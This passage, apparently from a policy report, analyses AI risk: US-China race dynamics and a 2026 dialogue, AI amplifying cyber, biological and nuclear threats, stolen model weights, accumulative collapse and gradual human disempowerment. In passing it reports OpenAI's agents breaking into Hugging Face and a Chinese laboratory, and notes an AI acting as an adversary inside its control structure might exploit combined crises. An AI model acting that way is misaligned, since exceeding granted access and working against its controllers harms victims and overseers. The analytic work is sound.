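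Warnings of a race can create one, even if they are false at first. If Chinese leaders hear often enough that the United States intends to dominate the world through AI, they may decide that they have to compete. In the moratorium model, a change in beliefs could be enough to turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, even if the technology stays the same. Suppose that leaders on both sides put *C* at 1.2. If they think the winner's advantage is 0.7, they are in a trust dilemma, because *C* is above the threshold of about 0.8. If speeches persuade them that the winner takes everything, the threshold rises to 1.6, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma because *C* is now below it.

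This argument implies that claims about the race affect the race itself. It does not prove that the United States should stop talking about China. If China is already racing in secret, silence would leave the American public unprepared.

### The dialogue announced in September 2026

The two governments have made one attempt to change the loop. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Axios reported this in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

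The different names may only reflect diplomatic habit, or they may show that Washington wants to discuss a future technology that could decide the balance of power, while Beijing wants to discuss AI in general. The second explanation would fit Mazarr's account of how each side sees the competition.

The incident channel is the more promising half. In Richardson's terms it could lower *k* and *l*, because a government that can ask about a strange event does not have to assume the worst. It would have been the obvious tool in the imagined case of OpenAI's agents inside a Chinese laboratory. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for much the same reason, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. But a channel only helps if someone has something to report, and in those nine days the American government would have had nothing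 to tell China.

The dialogue had no visible effect on the other terms. According to CBS News and the Associated Press, Trump said the day after the announcement that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI. That autumn, the scandal over Nvidia's chip exports gave American lawmakers a new grievance. An agreement to talk can survive all of this, as the hotline survived decades of missile building, but it does not change the pace of development.

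Rendall and colleagues suggest an easier step that needs no agreement. Either country could publish what it learns about keeping AI under control, since neither gains if the other loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. However, some safety techniques also make a model more useful, so a government would have to decide which ones it was willing to share.

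### Whether each side is reacting to the other

The spiral, the trust dilemma and the sabotage threat all depend on the two governments responding to each other. American and Chinese companies might instead be expanding because customers want their products, investors expect growth and domestic competitors are close behind. In that case *k* and *l* are near zero, *g* and *h* account for the expansion, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would do little to slow it.

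Spending in the United States and China can grow at the same rate without either country reacting to the other. For example, both could spend 40% more each year because chips get cheaper and demand grows. To tell whether they are reacting to each other, an analyst needs events that directly affect only one of them. The table lists some evidence that would help.

| Evidence | If the sides react to each other | If each follows its own motives |
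|---|---|---|
| One side releases an unexpectedly strong model | The other's budgets or rules soon depart from their trend | The trend continues |
| One side slows down for reasons of its own | The other eases off | The other carries on |
| Private records of how officials and companies decide | The rival's progress is a reason for the decision | The rival appears only in the public justification |
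| Companies lobby against rules that would not slow them down | They do not mention China | They mention China anyway |

Some of these events have already happened. DeepSeek's R1 surprised Washington in January 2025, so a researcher could compare American plans before and after it. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 were a chance to see whether anyone in China slowed down, although the pauses were probably too short to affect budgets.

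The evidence so far points more towards domestic and commercial motives. A government that thought it was in a race for survival would be unlikely to sell its rival advanced chips, and a rival that thought so would probably care less about applications and more about having the best model. This evidence is thin and describes only the present. Richardson's *k* and *l* depend on how much attention each government pays to the other, which can change faster than a data centre can be built. Each government could at least measure its own half of the feedback loop by checking the minutes of its meetings for how often the other country came up before a decision and how often it came up only afterwards.

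## AI combined with cyber, biological and nuclear threats

Governments usually deal with cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear weapons through separate agencies, laws and treaties. Frontier AI affects all three, because a general-purpose model that can check software for flaws may also be able to analyse a virus or sort intelligence reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) examines how these threats interact.

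The federation is a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists from the Manhattan Project. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, paid for the report and helped organise the workshops that informed it. The workshops covered AI and biosecurity, cyber, nuclear risk and military integration, and over 300 people attended. One author designs wargames, which the report recommends, and discloses this in a footnote.

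The report's central claim is that AI risk emerges from interactions between capable tools and the institutions and infrastructure they work through, so no single field or attacker accounts for it. This is an argument based on expert discussion and published research, not an observation or the result of a model. Even if many specialists at a workshop find a danger plausible, their agreement doesn't establish how likely it is.

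Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) found in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* that research and diplomacy treat AI threats topic by topic. Studies often cover one scenario, such as bioterrorism, and each diplomatic forum keeps to its own mandate. The talks on the United Nations' Global Digital Compact largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military uses were beyond their scope. The talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on AI that militaries develop, so a civilian model that somebody puts to military use can be left out of both.

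### One threat at a time

The table applies a security analyst's usual questions about attackers, targets and defences to three threats, mostly following the Federation of American Scientists.

| | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Biological attack | Nuclear or radiological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | States, their proxies, criminals | States, terrorist groups | States; terrorist groups for radiological attacks |
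| What AI adds | Speed and scale | Information and planning | Some help with planning |
| Access the attacker needs | A way into the network | Materials and laboratory skill | Nuclear or radioactive material |
| Target | Power, finance, transport, hospitals | Populations | Cities, nuclear facilities |
| Defence | Secure software, separated networks, backups | Screening of DNA orders, disease surveillance | Guarded material, deterrence, arms control |

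Analysing each threat separately makes it easier to see where AI matters most. The federation considers cyberattacks the most immediate problem because AI can help with many stages of an attack. It thinks AI is unlikely to let terrorists build advanced nuclear weapons in the near term. In biology, a model can supply information but not hands-on laboratory skill, so an analyst who considered only the information would overestimate the threat.

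The report combines these elements in a formula that American security agencies often use:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Polio vaccination made people less vulnerable and reduced the spread of the virus, so the risk fell sharply although the virus still exists. AI could have the opposite effect by increasing hazard, exposure and vulnerability. If it raised each by 20%, risk would rise by 73%, because the three factors are multiplied (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). The separate increases add up to only 60%, and the other 13 percentage points come from the interaction between the factors.

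The formula is less reliable when the factors depend on each other, as the federation acknowledges. Suppose an attacker splits their attempts evenly between two equally valuable targets and succeeds 40% of the time at each. If the defender halves the success rate at one target, the formula predicts that the average will fall to 30%. But an attacker who notices the change will switch to the other target, and the success rate will stay at 40%.

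### What changes when the threats are joined

Shared infrastructure can connect different threats. Military AI increasingly runs on commercial cloud services, which need electricity and network connections. An intrusion at an energy company could therefore disable a system that monitors an adversary's forces. An analyst studying attacks on the grid might consider only the damage from the blackout, while an analyst studying nuclear risk might assume that the electricity supply is reliable.

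How people interpret events can also connect these threats. A command post may serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on it meant to win a conventional battle could look like the start of a nuclear one. Even without any tampering, officers who fear that someone has corrupted their warning system's data may distrust a correct reading. Predicting how a government will interpret such events again takes expertise in international relations.

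To explain why such connections are hard to manage, the Federation of American Scientists draws on Perrow's theory of normal accidents and a theory based on studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. Those studies found that some organisations run dangerous systems safely for years. These organisations test constantly, learn from small failures and let the people closest to a problem stop the work. The federation doubts that these habits will transfer easily to AI, which is spread over many organisations, often acts too fast for people to intervene, and has inner workings that are hard to inspect.

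A chain of events that involves several threats makes this even harder. The power company, cloud provider, military command and foreign ministry could each have excellent safety practices, and still nobody would be responsible for the connections between them.

### A cyber disruption during a nuclear crisis

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a simple way to draw such chains. The analyst names a hazard (something that could cause harm), the event that releases it and the consequence, then uses a flowchart to fill in the steps between them. Chin calls this risk modelling rather than threat modelling, because "threat" implies that somebody intends the harm, and they may not.

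Here the hazard is a model good at hacking, the event is a network disruption during a nuclear crisis, and the consequence is an irreversible military action. The table shows this chain, which is based on mechanisms the Federation of American Scientists describes, and how much evidence supports each link.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps to disrupt a network | Partly observed | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but did not shut it down |
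| The disruption impairs warning or communication | Argued | Militaries depend on commercial infrastructure; outsiders know little about how far nuclear command does |
| Officials mistake the failure for an attack | Partly observed, without AI | Early-warning systems have given false alarms |
| Leaders act before anyone corrects the mistake | Assumed | No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch |
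| The other side responds and the crisis escalates | Argued | Leaders find it costly to back down after a public move |

Malicious software has already caused damage far from its target. NotPetya spread automatically between connected computer systems and caused an estimated $10 billion or more of damage without using AI.

The best-known false alarm, in 1983, supports the third link but also shows that a person can break the chain. A Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false. AI might make such judgement rarer, because people under time pressure tend to defer to a system that seems authoritative. They may also ignore a correct warning from a system that has recently been wrong. The federation expects both problems but says there are few, if any, cases of AI-supported decisions in a nuclear crisis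 to learn from.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each link in such a chain needs its own evidence. The attack on Hugging Face therefore makes the first link more believable, but it isn't evidence of how a president or a general would react.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the chain may still be worth studying. Suppose that in a given crisis there is a 10% chance of a serious disruption and a 20% chance that officials then mistake it for an attack. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that nobody corrects them before leaders take an irreversible step. The chance of the whole chain is

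0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.1%.

Now suppose the same disruption also cuts the line the two governments would use to clear up the mistake, which raises the last figure to 50%. The result is 1%, ten times higher, although disruptions are no more common.

The calculation also changes which defence looks best. Halving the number of disruptions would lower the 1% to 0.5%. A backup line on a separate network that worked nine times in ten would lower it to about 0.2%, even if it prevented no disruptions. An analyst who studied only cyberattacks would have had no reason to recommend the backup.

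### Harm that disables the response

In the broken line example, the first harm makes the second worse by disabling the response to it. This problem is central to Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis. In their main sequence, an AI-related failure has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and society then has to fail to recover. They analyse prevention and recovery separately, but warn that both may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure.

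An ordinary power cut shows how this can create a threshold. Engineers need telephones to coordinate a restart, and telephone networks need electricity. If the telephone network has eight hours of battery power, a fault that takes seven hours to repair causes a seven-hour outage. But if the repair would take nine hours, the telephones fail first, and the outage may last for days.

Something similar happened in health care in May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a criminal ransomware attack led Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems. The attack damaged the response to the pandemic by creating a second emergency. Doctors had to cancel many appointments, but the vaccination programme, the most urgent part of the response, kept running.

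Such cases fall far short of human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and under very different conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone. Anyone who argues that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate how likely it is that all three would fail.

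The response also complicates the way Chin sorts risks. He classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as linear, meaning that harm follows from the hazard step by step. He recommends traditional risk management for linear risks and methods such as STPA for risks with feedback and cascades. Treating an attack as linear works if the analysis stops at the release of a weapon. If the analysis continues into the emergency that follows, the attack is no longer linear, because overloaded hospitals lose staff to illness and become more overloaded. The choice of method therefore depends partly on how much of the event the analyst includes.

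### Stolen models and the race

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the model without paying to train it and can try to remove its safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants governments to treat protecting advanced weights as a matter of national security. It also warns that leaders who think a rival could gain a permanent lead may order more spying on the rival's laboratories and weaken their own safety rules.

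These pressures could form a reinforcing loop. Theft helps a rival keep up, so the leading company hurries to stay ahead and has less time to secure its next model, which makes that model easier to steal. The incentives are plausible, but the federation does not measure any of these links, so the loop is still a hypothesis.

The strongest reply is that theft makes hurrying pointless. If a rival copies every model three months after its release, the leader will be three months ahead whether it releases a model every year or every six months. Security that delayed each copy to nine months after release would triple the lead. A sensible leader would therefore respond to theft by slowing down to protect its models. The rival would also need many chips to run a stolen model widely and skilled researchers to build its successor.

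This reply would be convincing if the leading country had only one AI company. American companies also compete with each other, and one that delays a release to improve security may lose customers at home within weeks. It alone loses those sales, while its competitors share the benefit of keeping the model from a foreign rival. Governments could break the loop by requiring the same security from every company. A simple test of the loop would be whether companies that suffer a theft then spend more on security or just release their next model sooner.

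### Whether talk of national security weakens security

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, describe another feedback loop in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that people who invoke an AI race with China to speed up the military use of AI are lowering the standards that keep military systems reliable. Adversaries could exploit the resulting weaknesses, so a policy meant to strengthen the United States would leave it more exposed. If officials then took this exposure as proof that the country was falling behind, they might lower the standards again.

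The evidence is mainly historical. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. He proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the everyday risk people already accept, and that designers should aim for a far lower number. Starr believed that technical experts should measure a risk and leave society to decide whether to accept it.

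AI has no agreed limit of this kind. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have set their own standards instead. These groups also use established terms such as "safety case" more loosely than safety engineers do. A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Without a threshold and a defined use, it is unclear what a safety case has to show.

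The best reply is that waiting is also dangerous. Opening a nuclear plant two years late costs money, but people may die if an air defence system arrives two years late. A government could therefore reasonably accept a less reliable system in a war than in peacetime. This is a strong argument for changing the threshold, but not for removing it. Starr's limits date from a period of intense competition with the Soviet Union, so an arms race does not by itself make such limits impossible. Using a system that an enemy can manipulate may also be worse than having no system.

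Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they describe the AI safety field as an ally of rapid military adoption. Some of its members want the United States to race, but others campaign for a pause. The Federation of American Scientists, with money from one such campaigner, recommends independent review and tests with human operators before militaries use AI in high-risk decisions. It also mentions a February 2026 dispute over how the US Department of Defense could use Anthropic's models, in which Anthropic wanted tighter limits than the department did.

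The federation provides some support for one step of the loop. It reports that organisations often judge success by how many AI systems they have put into use and how quickly, which rewards them for deploying systems before they understand how those systems fail. To establish the rest, researchers would have to compare the failure rates that military programmes accepted before and after talk of a race became common, and show that adversaries had exploited the difference. Khlaaf and Myers West have not done this, so the loop as a whole is plausible but unproven.

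### Policies for several futures

The Federation of American Scientists looks for policies that would be useful under more than one view of AI, without trying to predict how AI will develop. It considers three views that people hold: AI is overhyped, it is a powerful but normal technology like electricity, or it may become an autonomous power beyond human control. If AI is overhyped, for example, better testing would keep governments from buying products that do not work. If AI is a normal technology, better testing would catch unreliable systems before hospitals or armies depended on them. If AI is becoming an autonomous power, measuring how much AI research AI does would give some warning.

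The table summarises the recommendations and gives a rough judgement of whether specialists in a single threat would have made them anyway.

| Recommendation | Example | Likely from specialists in one threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Build government expertise | A reserve of AI experts for emergencies | Yes |
| Test AI and watch for early warnings | Tests based on realistic attacks | Yes |
| Control the technology itself | Protection of model weights | Yes |
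| Control how institutions use AI | Looser coupling, wargames across several threats | Partly |
| Favour defenders | Early access to new models for operators of infrastructure | Yes |
| Prepare for failures | Backups, crisis communication, joint exercises | Partly |

Most of the federation's recommendations would make sense even if the threats never affected each other. A hospital needs backups whether or not a cyberattack coincides with an epidemic. The interactions mainly add reasons to loosen connections, practise combined emergencies and have agencies share warnings. They should also affect priorities, but the federation does not rank its recommendations, so a government with a limited budget would have to.

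### When adding interactions improves an assessment

Scenarios that combine several disasters are easy to write. The federation describes worst cases of five kinds: biological, nuclear or radiological, cyber, informational and loss of control. Taking any three of them in any order gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 chains, and a skilled writer could make all 60 sound alarming. Each extra step makes a scenario less likely, even though the added detail may make it more convincing. If each of six steps has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has less than a 2% chance of happening.

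An interaction between threats is worth adding when it identifies a specific dependency that somebody can inspect. "Cyberattacks could worsen a nuclear crisis" is too vague to check, but an engineer could quickly confirm that the line between the two capitals and its backup use the same exchange. The interaction should also change a decision. The backup line in the nuclear example meets this condition because it looked unimportant until the analyst considered the two threats together. A scenario in which an epidemic leads to a financial crash and then a wave of disinformation may well be realistic, but it adds nothing to the assessments of the health ministry, the central bank and the election authority if they would all still do what they had already planned.

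Security analysis helps narrow the list further. Two emergencies rarely coincide by chance, but an adversary can time an attack during a crisis, so analysts should prioritise combinations that someone would have a reason to cause. An AI system acting as an adversary inside its own control structure might also look for such combinations.

Exercises can test some of the remaining chains. The federation favours wargames because many of the dangers depend on how people interpret events under pressure, which tests of a model cannot measure. A wargame cannot reproduce the fear of a real nuclear crisis, and its designers choose which surprises the players face, but it can help with narrower questions. For example, a government could cut its main communication line without notice during an exercise and time how long officials take to reach their counterparts another way. If they do so within a few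 minutes every time, the analysts can give that chain lower priority and work on the next one.

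## Harms that accumulate across society

AI might do harm so gradually that no single event stands out, unlike the threats in the previous section, which begin with noticeable events such as a cyberattack or an epidemic. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Decisive risk comes from one overwhelming event, usually caused by a superintelligence. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

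In the best-known example of decisive risk, an imagined AI's owner tells it to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which many small emissions add up to a large effect.

The harms Kasirzadeh has in mind include disinformation, surveillance and job losses. Many researchers treat these as social problems, separate from existential risk and less serious. If she is right, this separation is a mistake, and a regulator who reduces these harms also reduces existential risk.

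### Four steps to a collapse

Kasirzadeh's systems analysis has four steps. The first is a disturbance, such as a fault in an AI model. The disturbance then spreads through a network, for instance to other systems that use the model's output. Its effects compound because those systems build on the error or send it back to where it began. Finally, the whole system may cross a threshold and change abruptly (a critical transition), much as a glass shatters under increasing pressure.

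The flash crash of 2010, described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), is a well-documented example of the first three steps. Automated trading programs fell into a feedback loop, and American share prices plunged. But prices recovered most of their losses within the hour, and regulators then introduced rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. The crash is therefore evidence of balancing loops as well as reinforcing ones.

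Her main scenario is a thought experiment set in 2040, so its figures are invented. In it, personalised propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, and people can no longer tell real recordings from fabricated ones. Criminals control networks of hacked household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. People censor themselves because governments watch them so closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth.

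Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Governments struggle to restore order because people distrust official information. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The trigger in this scenario is too large to illustrate the hypothesis that a weakened society could collapse after a fairly modest shock. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the scenario doesn't show how much of the collapse comes from the years of erosion. Much of the harm also comes from criminals and hostile states, so an analyst would need security methods to judge how likely it is.

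Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage spreads quickly but weaker evidence that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered and the same connections carried vaccines and aid.

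### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence without a collapse. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could do nearly all of this work, institutions would have less reason to serve people, who would also have less power to influence them.

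The evidence is mostly historical. Governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Even dictators have needed security forces whose members could refuse an order.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities. This limit would weaken if AI systems created, spread and consumed much of the culture themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies can now imitate Sydney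 easily, though the harm so far has been small.

Their argument contains several reinforcing loops between the economy, the state and culture, including these:

- AI replaces workers → AI companies gain money and political influence → governments protect jobs less → AI replaces more workers
- AI companies pay a larger share of taxes → governments depend less on citizens → citizens have less say over policy → governments hand more work to AI, and AI companies grow
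- people rely more on AI for news, advice and company → they find it harder to organise without AI → they resist its spread less → they rely on it more

An attempt to fix one part of society can weaken another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. That would solve the immediate problem of lost wages, but it would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer relied on their work.

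People who are getting richer might not notice that they are losing economic power. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 while workers' share of it falls from 60% to 40%, total wages still rise by a third, from 60 to 80. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise and then collapse before AI has automated every task. They call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have little influence. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

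The argument depends heavily on AI replacing people in almost every role. If even a few essential jobs still needed people, those workers could strike. And if a few thousand shareholders controlled the AI, most people would lose influence to those shareholders rather than to machines. Antitrust law and wealth taxes might be better remedies for that than anything aimed at AI.

The two arguments are easy to confuse, but they differ on several points.

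| | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What builds up | Damage to institutions | Institutions' independence from people |
| Is a final shock necessary? | Yes | No |
| State of institutions beforehand | Fragile | Possibly efficient and prosperous |
| Role of attackers | Large in the main scenario | Small |
| Value of backups and faster repairs | High | Low |

The last row matters most for policy. Chin defines gradual loss of control in Kasirzadeh's terms, as disruptions that build up until a critical event causes a catastrophe. But his flowchart follows the disempowerment argument, in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford to live. Stronger infrastructure would help against accumulating disruptions but would do almost nothing for displaced workers.

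### Structural risk

Both arguments belong to a line of research that began with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the immediate cause of harm, such as a malicious user or a faulty system. They proposed also studying structural risk, which involves how AI changes the incentives people face and how those incentives affect AI. After an avalanche, they write, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than to ask what triggered the slide.

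One example is a crash in early 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the system had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that too much braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. A better vision system would not have removed either pressure.

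Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into three classes:

- **Prior social causes.** Competition leads a company to release a model before testing it properly.
- **Prior AI system causes.** Social media algorithms may shift what people want to see towards more extreme content. Kilian describes this as widely believed.
- **Harmful feedback loops.** Rivals react to each other's advances, and each reaction increases the danger.

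The classes overlap, and Kilian admits that deciding which cause came first is a chicken-and-egg problem. In one of his examples, an AI that learns from an organisation's past decisions could gradually narrow the options the organisation considers. He lists this under prior social causes, although it is also a feedback loop.

The boundary of structural risk as a whole is also unclear. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that defining structural risks as those with especially important structural causes would leave the boundary vague. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a stricter test, under which a harm is structural if it arises between several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented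 it.

The attack on Hugging Face is probably not a structural harm, because OpenAI could have prevented it by separating its agents properly. A general decline in workers' bargaining power would be one, since no single employer could stop it. Google DeepMind's plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly because structural risks often require new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone. This focus is sensible only if others address the remaining risks.

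### What EU law means by systemic risk

Kolt and colleagues offer governments three recommendations based on complexity theory. The first is to act early, as described in the opening section, and on a large enough scale, even if this means relying on automated oversight with known flaws. The second is to keep adjusting rules as new information arrives, as some environmental managers do. The third is to choose risk thresholds that suit systems prone to cascades and rare, extreme losses.

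Kolt and colleagues examined four sets of AI rules and found that all of them could be changed, but none specified what information should prompt a change. They do not necessarily consider this a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every situation tend to fail. But flexible rules can also be revoked quickly. President Trump revoked one of the four, President Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025.

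The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" in a narrower sense than most complexity researchers do. It applies the term to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

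This approach makes the law much easier to enforce. A developer can estimate the computation before training begins, only a few companies exceed the threshold, and it is clear which company has to act. Nobody could write a comparable duty to prevent a gradual decline in public trust, because no single company causes it and officials could not easily tell when a company had complied.

The approach leaves out harms that depend on how many organisations use AI and how their uses interact. Suppose ten employers each use software that rejects 90% of applicants. If the ten programs judge independently, someone who applies to all ten employers has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being rejected by all of them. If the employers all use the same program and it judges the applicant the same way each time, the chance is 90%. Testing any one employer's software would show the same rejection rate in both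 cases. The Act regulates hiring software separately as a high-risk use, but those checks also mainly cover one system at a time.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) compares definitions from finance, nuclear safety and complexity science. Several describe systemic risk as the failure of a whole structure, which can be worse than the sum of the individual harms. The paper lists four levels at which AI could create such risk, from widespread dependence on a single model to the use of AI inside governments, courts and banks. *Expert Assessment* (2025) applies a similar idea to the environment. It defines AI's systemic environmental risks as those that come more from AI's effects on the rest of the economy than from the electricity and water it uses.

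Another objection is that risk can change after a system is approved. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that a low-risk system can become high-risk without any technical change, because companies find new reasons to use it or new ways to comply with the rules. Strict rules in one place can also push the risk somewhere with less monitoring.

Kolt and colleagues argue that the Act's definition largely ignores unpredictable and cascading risks. This is somewhat harsh, since the full definition includes harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain". The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest online platforms to assess their effects on elections and public debate. But no one has to combine these assessments. Kasirzadeh suggests a system closer to financial regulation, in which bodies that monitor different sectors share data on accumulating harms, while a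 central authority oversees the most advanced models.

### How to recognise a critical transition

A society monitoring accumulating harm would need to distinguish an approaching collapse from ordinary decline. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to do this and proposes system dynamics as a next step. One possible sign comes from a very small model that is not hers.

Let *D* be the damage to a society's institutions, from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing works). New damage arrives at a rate *s* per year. More damage gives people more to repair, but it also disables some of the people and equipment that do the repairs, so repairs proceed at the rate *D*(1 − *D*). Then

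d*D*/d*t* = *s* − *D*(1 − *D*).

Damage stays constant when *s* = *D*(1 − *D*). When *s* is below 0.25, two levels of damage satisfy this equation. Damage settles at the lower one, but if a shock pushes it past the higher one, repairs can no longer keep up and damage grows until nothing works. In the table, recovery time is how long it takes for about two-thirds of a small shock's effect to fade.

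| New damage per year (*s*) | Level at which damage settles | Size of shock that causes collapse | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 15 months |
| 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20 months |
| 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 30 months |
| 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60 months |

The society would survive a shock of 0.5 in the first two rows but collapse in the last two. Above *s* = 0.25, damage never settles, so the society collapses even without a shock. Raising *s* from 0.24 to 0.26 is enough to cross that threshold, although it is a smaller change than any between the rows.

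If damage did not interfere with repairs, repairs would proceed at the rate *D*. Damage would then rise in proportion to *s*, there would be no threshold, and recovery would always take 12 months. In this model, slowing recovery therefore distinguishes an approaching collapse from ordinary decline. Ecologists have looked for the same slowing in lakes.

Slower recovery from shocks would be hard to use as a warning sign of collapse for a whole society. Comparable shocks are rare, and recovery can slow because equipment is old or a government has cut a budget. A large enough shock can also cause a collapse before anyone notices a trend. The sign would be most useful for something that fails often, such as a power grid or a hospital's computer systems.

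Gradual disempowerment would need different measurements, because an automated power grid could recover from outages faster every year while people lost influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking workers' share of national income, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, and how many major company decisions AI makes. They also suggest tracking AI's role in culture and the complexity of legislation. The table compares possible indicators, including two that are not on their list.

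| Indicator | If damage is accumulating | If people are losing influence | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recover from outages | Gets longer | May get shorter | Old equipment |
| Workers' share of national income | May fall | Falls for many years | Less competition between employers |
| Major decisions that AI makes | May rise | Rises | Companies delegating decisions that people can still reverse |
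| Complexity of new laws | May rise | Rises | A long trend that began before AI |
| Policies that change after public opposition | Fewer, as government stalls | Fewer, even though government works well | A government with a large majority |

It would be strong evidence if workers' share of income and public influence both fell while AI's share of decisions rose, especially if these changes were largest in the countries or industries that had adopted AI most. No single row of the table would be conclusive. Kulveit and colleagues name the measures but do not say what values should cause concern.

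Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is relevant to parts of this argument. Under pressure for higher output, the software company described in the AI research section let more code skip human review. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure across society, but managers at one company can still reverse the decision. EleutherAI's simulation is less relevant here because it did not include voters or markets. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself until it far surpasses people. Ishizaki and Sugiyama say they assume no outside disruption except limited resources, so the model cannot show whether society would stop the process.

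### Elections, markets and courts

Jedlička's main objection is that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include only feedback that makes things worse, and treat people as onlookers. He expects organised resistance like that of the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, or the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world, because Europe's job protections and China's political controls would shape AI differently.

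The complaint is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues devote a section to checks and balances, and Kasirzadeh writes about the point at which stabilising feedback can no longer contain a crisis. But none of them estimates how strong the stabilising forces are. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an analyst has to establish the direction and strength of feedback separately for each system.

Conflict is also not always a balancing force. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, riots are part of the collapse. Jedlička himself warns of a "social singularity", an upheaval that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause before such AI exists, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank.

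Elections are the clearest balancing force so far, as the American votes against data centres in November 2026 showed. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments still need those voters' work and taxes, so the votes don't show what would happen once governments no longer needed them. Norway has stayed democratic despite its large oil revenues, but it is only a partial counterexample because it still needs workers. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that a country should protect its institutions before it automates its economy.

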